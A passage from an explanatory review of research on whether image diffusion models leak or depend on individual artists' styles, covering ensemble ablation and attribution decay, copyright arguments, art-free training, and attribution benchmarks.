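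The 92.5% for short prompts is some evidence against extreme leakage in SDXL. If these artists' styles appeared at full strength even when the prompt didn't ask for them, pictures made with and without an artist's name in the prompt would be hard to tell apart. But weaker leakage could easily go unnoticed. A detector can separate pictures with style scores of 0.3 and 0.7 even if the lower score would have been 0.2 had the model not trained on the artist's works.

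It is also unclear what the detector picks up. Adding an artist's name to "a picture of the ocean" may turn a photograph into a painting, so the detector could succeed just by distinguishing paintings from photographs. A harder test would compare pictures from prompts that name a painter with pictures from prompts that ask only for an oil painting.

The dataset could support a more direct test of leakage. For short SDXL prompts that name an artist, Su and colleagues report an average CLIP similarity of 0.570 between the generated pictures and the average of that artist's real works. They don't give the same figure for prompts without a name, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.570 came from the name. For the detection experiment, they also generated 11,000 pictures from prompts without an artist's name, and researchers could score these against every artist. However, about 10,000 of them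 came from long prompts, which can still contain style words such as "realistic 3d render" after the name is removed.

### Choosing neutral prompts

A neutral prompt should name a subject that doesn't suggest the artist. In a test for Van Gogh's style, for example, a car park is a better subject than a village at night. Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, point out that diffusion models are trained without explicit guidance about which parts of a picture are content and which are style. They found that how far a model separates the two depends on the prompt and the style, so one neutral subject may not suit every artist.

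Subjects that suit a study of named artists may be poor choices for testing whether a style appears unrequested. Su and colleagues asked ChatGPT for subjects "commonly featured in paintings" and removed those too far from what most artists paint. Such subjects make it easier for a model to show an artist's style, but they may also lead it to produce a painting when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

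A stronger design would use two groups of prompts for each artist, one with the artist's usual subjects and one with subjects they never painted, and report the results separately. If the likeness appears only with the usual subjects, the subject words probably trigger it. This could still be leakage, but a narrower kind than a style that appears whatever the subject. The medium named in the prompt also matters, since "a painting of a car park" already rules out a photographic default.

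The number of different prompts matters more than the number of pictures. Ten pictures of the same car park share a subject and wording, so they provide much less evidence than pictures from ten unrelated prompts. Su and colleagues allowed for this by resampling artists, prompts and starting noise when they calculated their margins of error. The trained classifier's 76.4% on short SDXL prompts has a margin of 3.0 points, even though the test used 10,000 pictures. If those pictures had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.4 points.

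### A base rate from artists outside the training set

Some likeness to Van Gogh will appear by coincidence. To estimate how much, a researcher could score the same neutral pictures against artists whose works the model can't have seen, such as painters who first showed their work after training ended. These artists should work in a similar medium and tradition to Van Gogh's, because a comparison with etchers would mostly show that the model's pictures tend to look like oil paintings.

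Suppose there are $m$ such artists, and $F_j$ is the average score of the neutral pictures against artist $j$. Van Gogh's score is $F_W$. A simple measure of how unusual it is would be

$$p_W = \frac{1 + \#\{j : F_j \geq F_W\}}{m + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the outside artists who score at least as high as he does. With 19 outside artists, none of whom reaches his score, $p_W$ is 0.05. A ledger that ranks 100 artists needs a stricter threshold, since about five of them would do this well by luck even if none had influenced the model.

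Comparing the outputs' likeness to Van Gogh's work with their likeness to the work of artists outside the training data would show how far the first exceeds what one would expect from an artist who had no influence. The excess could still come from Van Gogh's imitators. The comparison also requires that the other artists' work be absent from the training data, which is hard to establish when a developer doesn't disclose that data.

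The image generators may well have trained on work by the 10 artists that Su and colleagues call "held-out". The researchers kept these artists out of their classifiers' training and checked that their names did not appear in CSD's training captions. But they found the artists' pictures in LAION, and chose the names from a leaked list of artists whose work Midjourney allegedly used.

The check on CSD is still worth repeating. A style network may represent artists from its training set more accurately than other artists. If CSD was trained on Van Gogh but on none of the outside artists, a difference in scores could come from CSD rather than the image generator. The researcher should therefore use a scoring network trained on all of the artists or none of them.

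### Using several style scores

A likeness that appears in only one embedding may be an artifact of that network. Comparing several similarity measures can help identify such artifacts, and researchers already do this when studying models' default styles. For example, *Quantifying Stylistic Convergence in Stable Diffusion Models*, a master's thesis, compares four versions of Stable Diffusion using five sets of controlled prompts and three measures of visual similarity.

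However, agreement among scores is weaker evidence if the scores share the same faults. For example, all four networks that Frochte tested might score Shishkin's influence as Levitan's. Measurements of individual brushstrokes, or judgements by art historians who don't know which model made each picture, would be more independent.

The scores should also separate different aspects of style. Dinu and colleagues found that AI pastiches stayed close to the originals in texture and colour but varied widely in composition. Neutral prompts will probably produce a similar pattern, since a prompt for a car park gives a model little opportunity to reuse Van Gogh's layouts. A score that combines all three aspects could therefore hide leaked brushwork that a score for texture and colour alone would be more likely to detect.

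## Experiments that remove works and generate the image again

An artist's style that appears in neutral outputs might have appeared even without the artist's works in the training data. To test this, an experimenter can remove those works, train a new model, and generate the picture again from the same prompt and noise. Doing this for every artist in a large collection would normally require training a separate model for each one. Dai and Gifford found a way to avoid this in their 2026 paper and tested thousands of removals. Their main finding is attribution decay, meaning that removing any one unit of the training set changes a picture less as the set grows.

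### Switching off part of a model

Dai and Gifford train a couple of dozen networks, each on a different selection of the training data, and combine them into a "diffusion ensemble". At every step of generation, each network estimates the noise in the unfinished picture, and the ensemble uses the average estimate. To remove an artist's works, the researchers switch off every network trained on them and average the estimates from the rest. This method, which they call ablation, needs no retraining.

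Switching off those networks could easily remove other artists too. The solution dates from Dai and Gifford's *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), and it gives each unit of training data a code made of 1s and 0s. A 1 in the third position means that the third network trains on that unit, and a 0 means that it doesn't. A small version, with four painters and four networks, could look like this:

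| Painter | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To remove A, the experimenter switches off networks 1 and 2. Network 3 was trained on B and C, and network 4 on C and D, so the ensemble still covers every other painter. If the four networks estimate the noise in one pixel at 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the full ensemble uses their average, 0.35, and the ensemble without A uses the average of the last two, 0.4.

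This works as long as the codes all differ and all contain the same number of 1s. A fifth painter with the code 1000 would break the method, because only network 1 would be trained on that painter's work, and removing A would switch that network off.

Using four networks for four painters saves nothing over using one network per painter, but the number of available codes grows very fast as networks are added. Most of the ensembles in Dai and Gifford's 2024 paper had 22 networks, and there are 705,432 codes of length 22 with eleven 1s. Thirty-three networks would be enough to give each of a billion images its own code.

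Gifford describes the method as exact in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). It is exact in the sense that the remaining networks contain no trace of the removed works, but the ablated ensemble is not quite the same as one trained without the artist. In the small example, removing A leaves two networks trained on C and only one each on B and D, so C's paintings count for more than before. Dai and Gifford proved that avoiding this imbalance would take at least as many networks as there are units, which defeats the purpose.

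Ablation also leaves fewer networks to average, and that alone can change a picture. In an early test with seven networks and seven kinds of handwritten digit, removing all training examples of the digit shown in a picture turned it into a different digit 93% of the time, compared with 43% when the examples removed were of some other digit. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the 43% came from the change in training data and how much from having only four networks left.

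This side effect makes small changes more convincing. If a picture hardly changes even though half the ensemble is gone, the removed works probably weren't needed for it. Large changes are harder to interpret, especially with small training sets, where the networks disagree more.

In the art ensembles, a removed painting could also still influence the result through a component borrowed from Stable Diffusion. The ensembles generate pictures in a compressed form, and this component turns them into pixels. Dai and Gifford acknowledged in 2024 that it was trained on a vast amount of data that may overlap with their own, though any single painting's effect on it is likely to be tiny.

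### The counterfactual radius

For each picture, the researchers save the starting noise and all the noise that the software adds along the way. They then regenerate the picture once for every unit, with that unit removed. The counterfactual radius is the distance from the original to the most different of these alternatives:

$$\mathrm{CR}(y) = \max_i \, d(y,\, y_{-i})$$

Here $y$ is the original picture, $y_{-i}$ is the alternative without unit $i$, and $d$ measures distance. If removing painters A, B, C and D moves a picture by 2, 9, 1 and 3, its radius is 9, and B mattered most. If no removal moves it by more than 1, no single painter mattered much.

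Dai and Gifford measured the distance between images in two main ways. One compares pixel values after scaling every image to the same size, and the other compares embeddings from a version of CLIP. They trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and artworks. For each ensemble, they averaged the radii of 25 to 100 generated images.

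These averages roughly follow a power law,

$$\overline{\mathrm{CR}} \approx a\,N^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Each doubling of the training set then shrinks the radius by the same percentage. The fit accounts for 85% of the variation in the pixel radius and 59% in the CLIP radius, both on logarithmic scales.

Larger training sets usually contain more units, so the maximum is taken over more alternatives and is more likely to be large by chance. The radius still fell, which makes the trend more convincing.

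The exact curve is less certain, because its 24 points come from collections that differ in subject, colour and resolution, and the rate of decay varies among them. In 2024, Dai and Gifford extrapolated an earlier fit to 100 million images, about 600 times the size of their largest training set, and got a pixel radius of about 7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical shift of 0.016 per value, slightly less than the shift from saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG.

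### Ruling out other explanations

The researchers repeated the measurement under several other conditions, and the radius fell each time.

| Condition | Training images | Training set sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch instead of ablation | Digits | 256 and 1,024 |
| Text prompts | Celebrity photographs | 712 to 162,770 |
| Labels saying which digit to draw | Digits | 256 to 8,192 |
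| Removing the same share of the data each time | Digits | 256 to 8,192 |
| Showing every image the same number of times | Celebrity photographs | 10,627 and 162,770 |

The retraining check matters most because it involves no ensemble. For the set of 256 digits, Dai and Gifford trained one model on all the images and 256 more that each left out a different one. They did the same for the set of 1,024, for a total of 1,282 models. They repeated all three digit checks on pictures of clothing, and attribution still decayed. So averaging networks doesn't explain the decay, at least for small sets of simple images.

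There is less evidence that ablation and retraining agree about a particular picture. In the 2024 experiment with 384 training images, the eight images most similar to an output overlapped with the eight most influential ones for 272 of 1,024 outputs with ablation and 283 with retraining. Influence therefore coincides with resemblance about equally often under both methods, but the methods could still identify different images as influential.

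Removing the same share of the data changed the generated pictures less in the largest training set, of 8,192 digits, than in the smallest, of 256. The researchers split each set at random into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, which took out two or three images from the smallest set and about 85 from the largest. The weaker effect of removing a single image from a larger set is therefore not just due to that image being a smaller share of the data.

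### People and artists

In 16 of the 24 ensembles, the unit was a single image. In six it was all the photographs of one person, and in two it was all the works of one artist. In all three groups, the radius was smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest.

For artists, that means comparing just two training sets. According to the 2024 paper, one has 1,336 works by 744 artists and the other has 50,000 works by 2,108 artists. Removing an artist therefore took out, on average, fewer than two works from the smaller set and about 24 from the larger one, yet it had less effect in the larger set.

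However, the two sets differ in more than size. The smaller is MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks, while the larger comes from ArtBench, a much broader collection of paintings. The MetFaces ensemble also produced noticeably blurrier pictures than an ordinary diffusion model. Two data points aren't enough to tell how much of the drop came from the number of images. The p-value for the drop is below $10^{-22}$, but that only rules out chance in which generated pictures were chosen.

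Pictures from one ensemble also vary a good deal in how much they change when an artist's works are removed. The study's opening illustration shows a portrait made by the MetFaces ensemble beside the 744 alternatives produced by leaving out each artist in turn, and they look much the same. But the picture that changed when the researchers removed Robert Campin's works came from an ensemble trained on the same collection.

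### Pictures that no removal changed

Removing a unit nearly always changes an image with continuous pixel values slightly, so the radius is almost never exactly zero. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 images it generated, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever unit they removed.

The conditions favoured this result. According to Dai and Gifford (2024), this ensemble had 20 networks, and its 59,984 training digits were split into 190 random groups. There are exactly 190 codes of length 20 with two 1s, so removing a group apparently switched off just two of the 20 networks, whereas the main ensembles lost about half. Each group was also a random mix of about 316 digits, so it was unlikely to be the only source of anything. The 14 pictures show that an output can exist for which no single group was necessary, but not how common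 such outputs are in models that make art.

### When the closest match is the wrong source

If no unit is necessary, then attributing an output to the training picture it most resembles will often mislead. To measure how often, Dai and Gifford matched each output to the closest training picture, removed the unit that picture belonged to, and regenerated the output. They then searched for the closest match again, with the removed works still included in the search. If the new picture matched the same unit, the original attribution was wrong by their standard, because that unit had no influence on the new picture.

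Sometimes the match changes for other reasons, such as the smaller ensemble. To correct for this, they also removed a random unit that they had not matched to the output. The false attribution rate is

$$\mathrm{FAR} = \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of outputs that keep their match when the matched unit is gone, and $p_2$ is the share that keep it when a random other unit is gone. With $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.8$, the rate is 0.75. The researchers cap it at 1.

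The rate rose as training sets grew. To test this separately for each collection, they trained 62 ensembles on digits and 62 on pictures of clothing, each on a different amount of data, and the rate rose almost without interruption in both series. Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing and technology for over 20 years, writes in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* that the rate approaches 1 and that artists should stop basing legal cases on resemblance.

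The two pictures described earlier fit this pattern. Removing Campin's works changed the picture from the small set, while removing Thomas Jones's works hardly changed the picture from the large set that most resembled his *View of Castel Gandolfo*. These are single pictures from two ensembles with very different training data, so they illustrate the trend but add little evidence for it.

"False" has a narrow meaning here. If a composition came from two redundant painters together, such as the earlier pair with the same style, naming either one as the source counts as false, even though both contributed.

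The formula also assumes that a correct attribution would always change after the removal. But removing Jones's works might change the paint handling and not the layout, and the generated image would still match *View of Castel Gandolfo*. A high false attribution rate is good evidence that the closest training picture wasn't necessary, but it doesn't show that the picture contributed nothing. The study also didn't test matching by a style score such as CSD.

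### Models that share no training images

An earlier experiment removed far more data than a single artist's works. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of models on celebrity photographs, with no photograph shared between the two training sets. They then generated a picture from each model using the same noise.

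When trained on up to 100 photographs each, the models reproduced their own training images, so their outputs were unrelated. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the closest photograph in either training set. The researchers conclude that the models had become almost independent of the particular photographs they trained on. They attribute this to constraints built into the networks, which favour smooth regions and regular contours and so suit real images well.

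This helps explain why ablation has so little effect on large ensembles. If networks trained on different selections of data converge on the same estimate of the noise, switching off half of them barely changes the average.

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026), models trained on separate sets of 30,000 faces again made similar pictures, even when their architectures differed. A linear denoiser, a far simpler program that can use only the average image and how pixel values vary together, also made similar pictures. Much of the similarity may therefore come from crude statistics that any large sample of faces would share.

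The noise added during generation also accounts for much of the similarity between images. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, used Kadkhodaie and colleagues' trained models and varied the noise separately. When two runs shared the noise added during generation, their images had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.02 when they didn't. Sharing the starting noise as well made little difference. Two models trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each also produced very similar images with shared noise, so close agreement doesn't require an enormous training set.

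Fixing the starting noise alone may therefore not be enough for an auditor. If the software adds fresh noise at each step, the village picture could change completely for reasons unrelated to Van Gogh. Dai and Gifford avoided this problem by saving all of the noise.

Models trained on different images agree less in fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) had two models, trained on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity photographs, remove noise from the same pictures. Their results were similar when the noise was heavy but diverged when it was light. Light noise hides only fine detail, and brushwork is largely fine detail, so two models could agree on a painting's composition and still differ in its brushwork. None of these studies tested paintings, however.

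The random split of the data also limits the comparison with art. Two large random samples of celebrity photographs contain much the same kinds of faces, and a random split of an art collection would likewise put some Van Goghs in each half. To learn what his works contribute, an experimenter would have to keep them out of at least one half.

### What follows for style leakage

If the village at night stays the same after an experimenter removes all of Van Gogh's works from the training data, then his works weren't necessary for that picture or its style. Dai and Gifford's results suggest that this outcome is more likely for a large model than one might guess from the picture's resemblance to a Van Gogh.

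These results don't show that style leakage is absent from large models. The radius shrank but rarely reached zero, and the distances don't isolate style. A change in brushwork might add little to the pixel distance, and CLIP responds strongly to subject. Dai and Gifford's main analysis also averages over at most 100 pictures. If one picture in a hundred owed its style to one artist, a sample of 100 would contain no such picture about 37% of the time.

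The larger limit is that the researchers removed only one unit at a time. The codes don't guarantee that any network will remain after two are removed. In the small example, removing A and C together would switch off all four networks. In an ensemble of 22, removing one artist leaves 11 networks, removing two leaves five or six on average, and removing five usually leaves at most one. To test a whole school, the researchers would have to treat it as a single unit and train a new ensemble.

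Tests on simple images suggest that removing a whole school of art could greatly change a model's output. When Dai and Gifford removed every example of one kind of digit or garment, the ensemble generated that kind much less often. Retraining without those examples had a comparable effect. A digit class is easier to define than Post-Impressionism, but the experiment shows that ablation detects influence when the removed group contains nearly all the examples of something.

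That also explains how other researchers can report success at tracing outputs to training data. Dai and Gifford point out that most of them test their methods by removing large groups of influential images at once. They say their own results don't rule out attribution to groups, but they expect that refining such methods will not make attribution to individual images, people or artists possible.

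Averaging may itself reduce leakage. Only about half of the networks train on any one artist's works, so the other networks dilute what these learn from that artist, which doesn't happen in an ordinary model. The ensembles performed comparably to ordinary models on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images as a group resemble real ones, but models with similar FID scores can differ in how much they depend on individual artists. The retrained models address this concern only for small pictures of digits and clothing.

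Some press coverage went well beyond the results of these experiments. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggested that a model's output might still resemble Picasso's work even if all of it were removed from the training data. MIT News' *Does generative AI actually copy artists?*, a summary of an article in *Fast Company*, credits the researchers with discovering that models can replicate the style of an artist whose work is missing from the data. Both claims could be true, but the study didn't test them. Its prompted ensembles were trained on celebrity photographs, so they couldn't be used to test prompts for a painting in the style of a removed artist. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* called it "impossible" to link an artist's body of work to a diffusion model's images, although removing Campin's works did change one image.

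A closer test of leakage would use an ensemble of networks that trained on art and accepts prompts. The experimenter could give it neutral prompts and measure how style scores change when the networks trained on a given artist's work are switched off. Repeating this for each artist would estimate $L(W)$ for the whole collection from a few dozen networks, though side effects of the ablation could distort the estimates.

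### The argument over copyright

To prove infringement in the United States, an artist has to show that the defendant copied the work, often by showing that the defendant had access to it and that the two works are similar. In 2024, Dai and Gifford suggested that unattributable pictures might circumvent copyright standards, because a model can produce them without access to any given work. In their 2026 paper, they argue more cautiously that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", provided that the developer collects training data on a large enough scale.

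This seems to confuse needing a work with having access to it. The paper supports its point by citing a guide to clean-room procedures, in which engineers who have never seen a product build their own version to prove that they didn't copy it. An ablated ensemble resembles those engineers, but the disputed picture came from the full model, which trained on the work. Cohen reports an objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that also applies here, that someone who copied a work isn't excused because they could have copied it from somewhere else. Still, the regenerated picture could be useful evidence that a resemblance is a coincidence.

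Duplicates create a worse problem. Suppose a training set contains a thousand photographs of *The Starry Night*, each treated as a separate unit, and the model reproduces the painting exactly. Removing any one photograph changes nothing, so the copy has a radius near zero and counts as unattributable. Melcher makes a similar point in Kaptur, that a work survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions after ablation removes a file. Even treating all of Van Gogh's works as one unit wouldn't help if the photographs were filed under other names. Dai and Gifford expect that removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute.

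In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) similarly asked Dai whether a model could still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if a developer removed everything by David Hockney from the training data. Dai called the scenario speculative but thought it possible if traces of the painting remained in the data. Yavuz adds that a defendant could then argue there was no infringement because the original wasn't in the dataset. But Elkin-Koren and colleagues point out, in discussing "safe" models, that parodies and derivative pictures can carry a painting's protected expression.

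Dai and Gifford also describe how to produce pictures that are guaranteed to be unattributable. A developer generates pictures, computes the radius of each, and keeps only those with a radius below a threshold. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt these advances if they want to claim that their outputs aren't infringing derivatives of the internet. Melcher objects that this presents being unable to trace anyone's work as a compliance achievement. Duplicates are another reason for doubt. An exact copy of a much-reproduced painting could pass the filter, so a developer would at least have to add a search for near-copies.

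The law professor James Grimmelmann drew a different lesson from the study. If attribution worked, he told MIT, it would show whether a similarity was due to copying or coincidence. The study gives reason to think that attribution will fail for the models people care about, so courts and technologists will need other ways of assessing copying. On this reading, a failed attribution is not evidence that no copying took place.

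Dai doesn't regard the result as a complete defence for AI companies either. He told Yavuz that if every artist joined a class action and the developer had to remove every artwork, "obviously the model wouldn't exist". The model can do without any one artist because the works of others are similar enough to make up for the loss, but it still depends on artists as a group. Dai also noted the irony that, if training on people's work is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

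Yavuz points out that a company could still be liable for how it trained its model, regardless of any particular output. Melcher thinks artists would do better to argue that generated images may drive down the price of licensed ones. That argument doesn't require tracing any image to its source, but US judges disagree about it. In June 2025, Judge Alsup rejected it in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and compared AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria called that comparison inapt and wrote that market dilution would often decide such cases. He still ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs hadn't made the argument or gathered evidence for it.

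## Experiments that withhold a style or add one

A model trained on a large collection with one artist removed can still learn from all the others. A stricter test withholds nearly all art. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model needs earlier exposure to art to pick up a style. It trained an image model almost entirely on photographs, then tried to teach it individual artists' styles from a few works each.

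### Filtering out the art

The researchers started with SA-1B, a large collection of photographs, and captions written by a vision-language model. Some photographs contained incidental art, such as tapestries, statues and logos, so the researchers filtered the collection in two stages. First they dropped every picture whose caption contained a word like "painting", "sketch", "mosaic" or "cubism", which removed 4.7% of the collection. Then they used CLIP to compare each picture with 30 art terms and dropped those that scored too high, which removed another 16.7%. The cutoff was strict enough to exclude even a photograph of a man painting. About 9.11 million pictures remained.

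The model has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the researchers trained its image components from scratch, including the one that turns compressed pictures into pixels. Dai and Gifford had used a pretrained version of that component. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from about 600 million pictures, and Ren and colleagues estimate that more than 191 million of them contain art.

Some art got through the filter. One of the researchers inspected random samples of 10,000 pictures and found art in 315 before filtering and 71 afterwards. The 71 included 38 sculptures, 12 logos, 12 installations and three drawings, but no paintings. Finding no paintings in a sample this size still allows a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, so the full training set could contain some 2,700 paintings, and probably a similar number of drawings. The paper sometimes describes the model as having "minimal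 exposure" to art, which is more accurate than its description elsewhere of the model as having none.

Art could also have entered the model through its text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, which was trained with images as well as captions. Ren and colleagues instead used BERT, which was trained only on text. That text may have described Van Gogh's swirling strokes, but BERT was never trained on images of them. The researchers also taught the styles under a meaningless word, "sks", so that an artist's name couldn't bring in anything BERT had learned about that artist.

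To check for a hidden ability to imitate art, the researchers tried textual inversion, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and searches for an artificial word that makes the model reproduce the look of some example pictures. If a model can already imitate Van Gogh's style, such a word should exist for his paintings. The search found one for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not for the photographic model. A failed search doesn't prove that the ability is absent, and the researchers show this test for only one artist.

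Two other methods, StyleAligned and StyleID, gave similar results. Both copy the style of a reference picture without further training, so they depend on what the model can already generate. Across five artists, StyleAligned's average CSD score was 0.43 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.12 on the photographic model, while StyleID's was 0.29 and 0.11. Some of the gap may come from the photographic model's much smaller training set rather than the lack of art in it.

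Ren and colleagues acknowledge that artistic choices can also enter the training data through photographs. Photographers choose composition, lighting and framing, and no filter for paintings will remove those choices.

### Teaching a style from about twenty works

For each of 17 artists, the researchers picked between nine and 50 paintings with a consistent style, 22 on average. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights $\theta'$ that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Training lowers

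$$\lVert \varepsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(x_t,t,c^*) - \varepsilon\rVert^2 + w\,\lVert \varepsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(x_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is a plain caption of the painting, such as "people walking along a riverside path", and $c^*$ is the same caption followed by "in the style of sks art". The first term is the usual training objective, and it ties the look of the paintings to the added phrase. The second term penalises the adapter for changing the model's noise estimates when the phrase is missing. The researchers set its weight $w$ to 50.

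With the adapter, the photographic model had an average CSD score of 0.34, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. The adapted model followed the rest of the prompt slightly less well. The suggested cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.8 don't apply to these scores, because they are meant for similarity to an artist's average embedding, while these scores average the similarities to individual paintings.

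The researchers also showed online workers three works by an artist and asked which of two generated pictures matched them better. After discarding workers who rushed or failed a check, they had 2,242 responses from 42 people. These workers chose the photographic model over the name-prompted Stable Diffusion 76.2% of the time, but over StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 31.5% of the time.

The first of these comparisons favors the adapter, which had just been trained on a couple of dozen hand-picked paintings, while Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. The CSD scores also apparently used the same paintings as references. In a fairer test, both models had adapters and restyled existing pictures, and raters preferred the photographic model 52.6% of the time, close to a tie. This is the study's best evidence that a model doesn't need to train on millions of artworks before it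 can learn a style from a few. However, results with the adapter may understate how well Stable Diffusion can learn a style. In the five-artist comparison, the adapter scored 0.21 on Stable Diffusion and 0.35 on the photographic model.

Alan Kenny, a living artist, let the researchers train an adapter on 11 of his works. He thought the resulting compositions were weak, but said "I see me in them, yes, very strongly" and recognised his way of shading landscapes and shapes.

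These results all show a model imitating a style on request. The second term in the training objective discourages leakage by teaching the model to produce ordinary pictures when the prompt doesn't ask for the style. The term also improved imitation on request, raising the CSD score in the restyling task from 0.14 to 0.29. Ordinary training has no such term, so when a model learns Van Gogh's style from captioned web pictures, the training does less to keep that style out of other pictures.

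### What the pictures owe to photographs

Ren and colleagues also tried to trace the adapted model's pictures to their sources, using a similarity method to list the five photographs and five paintings that seemed most responsible for each picture. For a buffet table in Picasso's style, the five highest-ranked images overall were all paintings. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, photographs ranked highest. They conclude that photographs remain a significant influence, but they don't estimate how much of a picture is due to them.

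The lists couldn't provide such a share, because nobody removed any of the listed images to see what would change. The photographs also outnumber each artist's paintings by about 400,000 to one, so a few of them will probably match any picture quite well by chance.

Even with removal experiments, it would be hard to define how much of an output is due to the paintings and how much to the photographs. The model doesn't produce the style without the paintings, and without the photographs it would have about 20 pictures to learn from and would probably copy them, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues' models did with training sets of up to 100. If the effect being measured is a new scene in the artist's style, both sources are necessary, so leave-one-out influence assigns the whole effect to each, while the Shapley value assigns exactly half to each, whichever artist it is. Neither method identifies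 which features of the picture came from which source.

### Adding a known influence

The similarity method came from *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023). Attribution methods are difficult to test because nobody knows the true sources of an ordinary generated picture. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a new image or a small group of images (the exemplar) and generated pictures from prompts that called for what it had just learned, so the exemplar was known to have influenced them. They called this method Attribution by Customization and the training "add-one-in". Each model took about six minutes to tune.

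They tuned 6,930 models, each on a single photograph of an object, and 11,362 models, each on a group of works in one style. Most of the style groups came from Behance, a site where people post creative work, and averaged about seven images. Another 255 groups each contained works by one well-known artist, such as Cézanne or Botero, and averaged 12 images. The models produced more than four million pictures from prompts that ChatGPT suggested and templates like "A picture of flowers in the style of V* art", where V* stands for the new style.

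To test an attribution method, Wang and colleagues mixed the exemplar's images with a million random LAION images and had the method rank them all by how likely each was to have influenced a generated image. One of their measures, Recall@10, is the share of the exemplar's images that appear in the top ten, so if two of an exemplar's eight paintings are in the top ten, the score is 0.25. Random ranking would score about 0.00001, and existing image networks averaged about 0.2 for styles.

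Fine-tuning on an exemplar differs from including a picture in ordinary training, because the model is trained on the exemplar last, on its own and many times. Ren and colleagues trained their adapters in a similar way, using each painting about 230 times in 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues also left out object categories where the tuned models didn't reproduce the exemplar faithfully, so their benchmark favours strong influences.

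The model's original training images also complicate the benchmark. One exemplar is a set of paintings by the Impressionist Alfred Sisley, whose work is probably in LAION too. If a method picks a Sisley from LAION instead of one from the exemplar, the benchmark counts this as a mistake, even though that picture may have contributed to the output. Wang and colleagues accept that pretraining images add noise to their labels, but consider the data useful in aggregate because tuning gives the exemplar extra weight.

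Stable Diffusion may have been able to produce pictures in Sisley's style before the tuning. If so, the exemplar changed the model's weights, but the model could have produced much the same picture without it. A picture "influenced by construction" therefore need not have depended on the exemplar in the leave-one-out sense. An experimenter could check this by giving the untuned model the same starting noise and a prompt with Sisley's name.

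To test how far their benchmark generalises, Wang and colleagues tuned models on larger sets of unrelated photographs. They then measured how well an image network's benchmark score predicted its success at finding those photographs.

| Unrelated photographs used for tuning | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

With 1,000 photographs, a good benchmark score is almost no evidence that a network can find the sources. Ordinary training spreads influence over hundreds of millions of pictures, and attribution decay suggests that each one then has even less effect.

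### A mark that returns without a request

Wang and colleagues' prompts asked for the added style, but *Silent Branding Attack* shows that objects and logos from the training pictures can appear in a model's output without being requested. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. When they asked for "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared anyway. Logos also appeared unrequested, and did so more often when a larger share of the training pictures contained them.

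This follows from the training objective. The network can learn to paint the toy in response to a word if captions mention it, but if the toy is present regardless of the caption, the network lowers its error by predicting a toy for any caption.

A painter's brushwork could leak in the same way. A caption like "boats in a harbour" describes the boats but not the thick strokes used to paint them. If many harbour pictures have thick strokes and captions like this, the model may learn to associate harbours with thick strokes. Ren and colleagues instead put the style into the caption and penalised any change when the style was missing from it.

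But *Silent Branding Attack* doesn't show that styles leak, because a logo looks nearly the same wherever it appears, while brushwork changes with the subject. The conditions were also extreme. In the tests with prompts of every kind, at least a quarter of the training pictures had the logo, and even when all of them did, it appeared in fewer than half of the outputs on average. Van Gogh's works make up less than 0.01% of Stable Diffusion's training data. However, an artist's share of the pictures with similar captions may matter more, and Van Gogh's could be much larger among pictures with captions about starry skies over villages.

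### How many works a model needs

An artist's works also make up a very small share of the data in ordinary training, so a model may need many more of them to learn the style than it does in fine-tuning. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated the imitation threshold, the smallest number of training images a model needs to recognisably imitate a style when prompted for it. Measuring the threshold directly would mean training a series of models with different numbers of works by the same artist, which they estimate could cost $10 million for one artist with 100,000 images.

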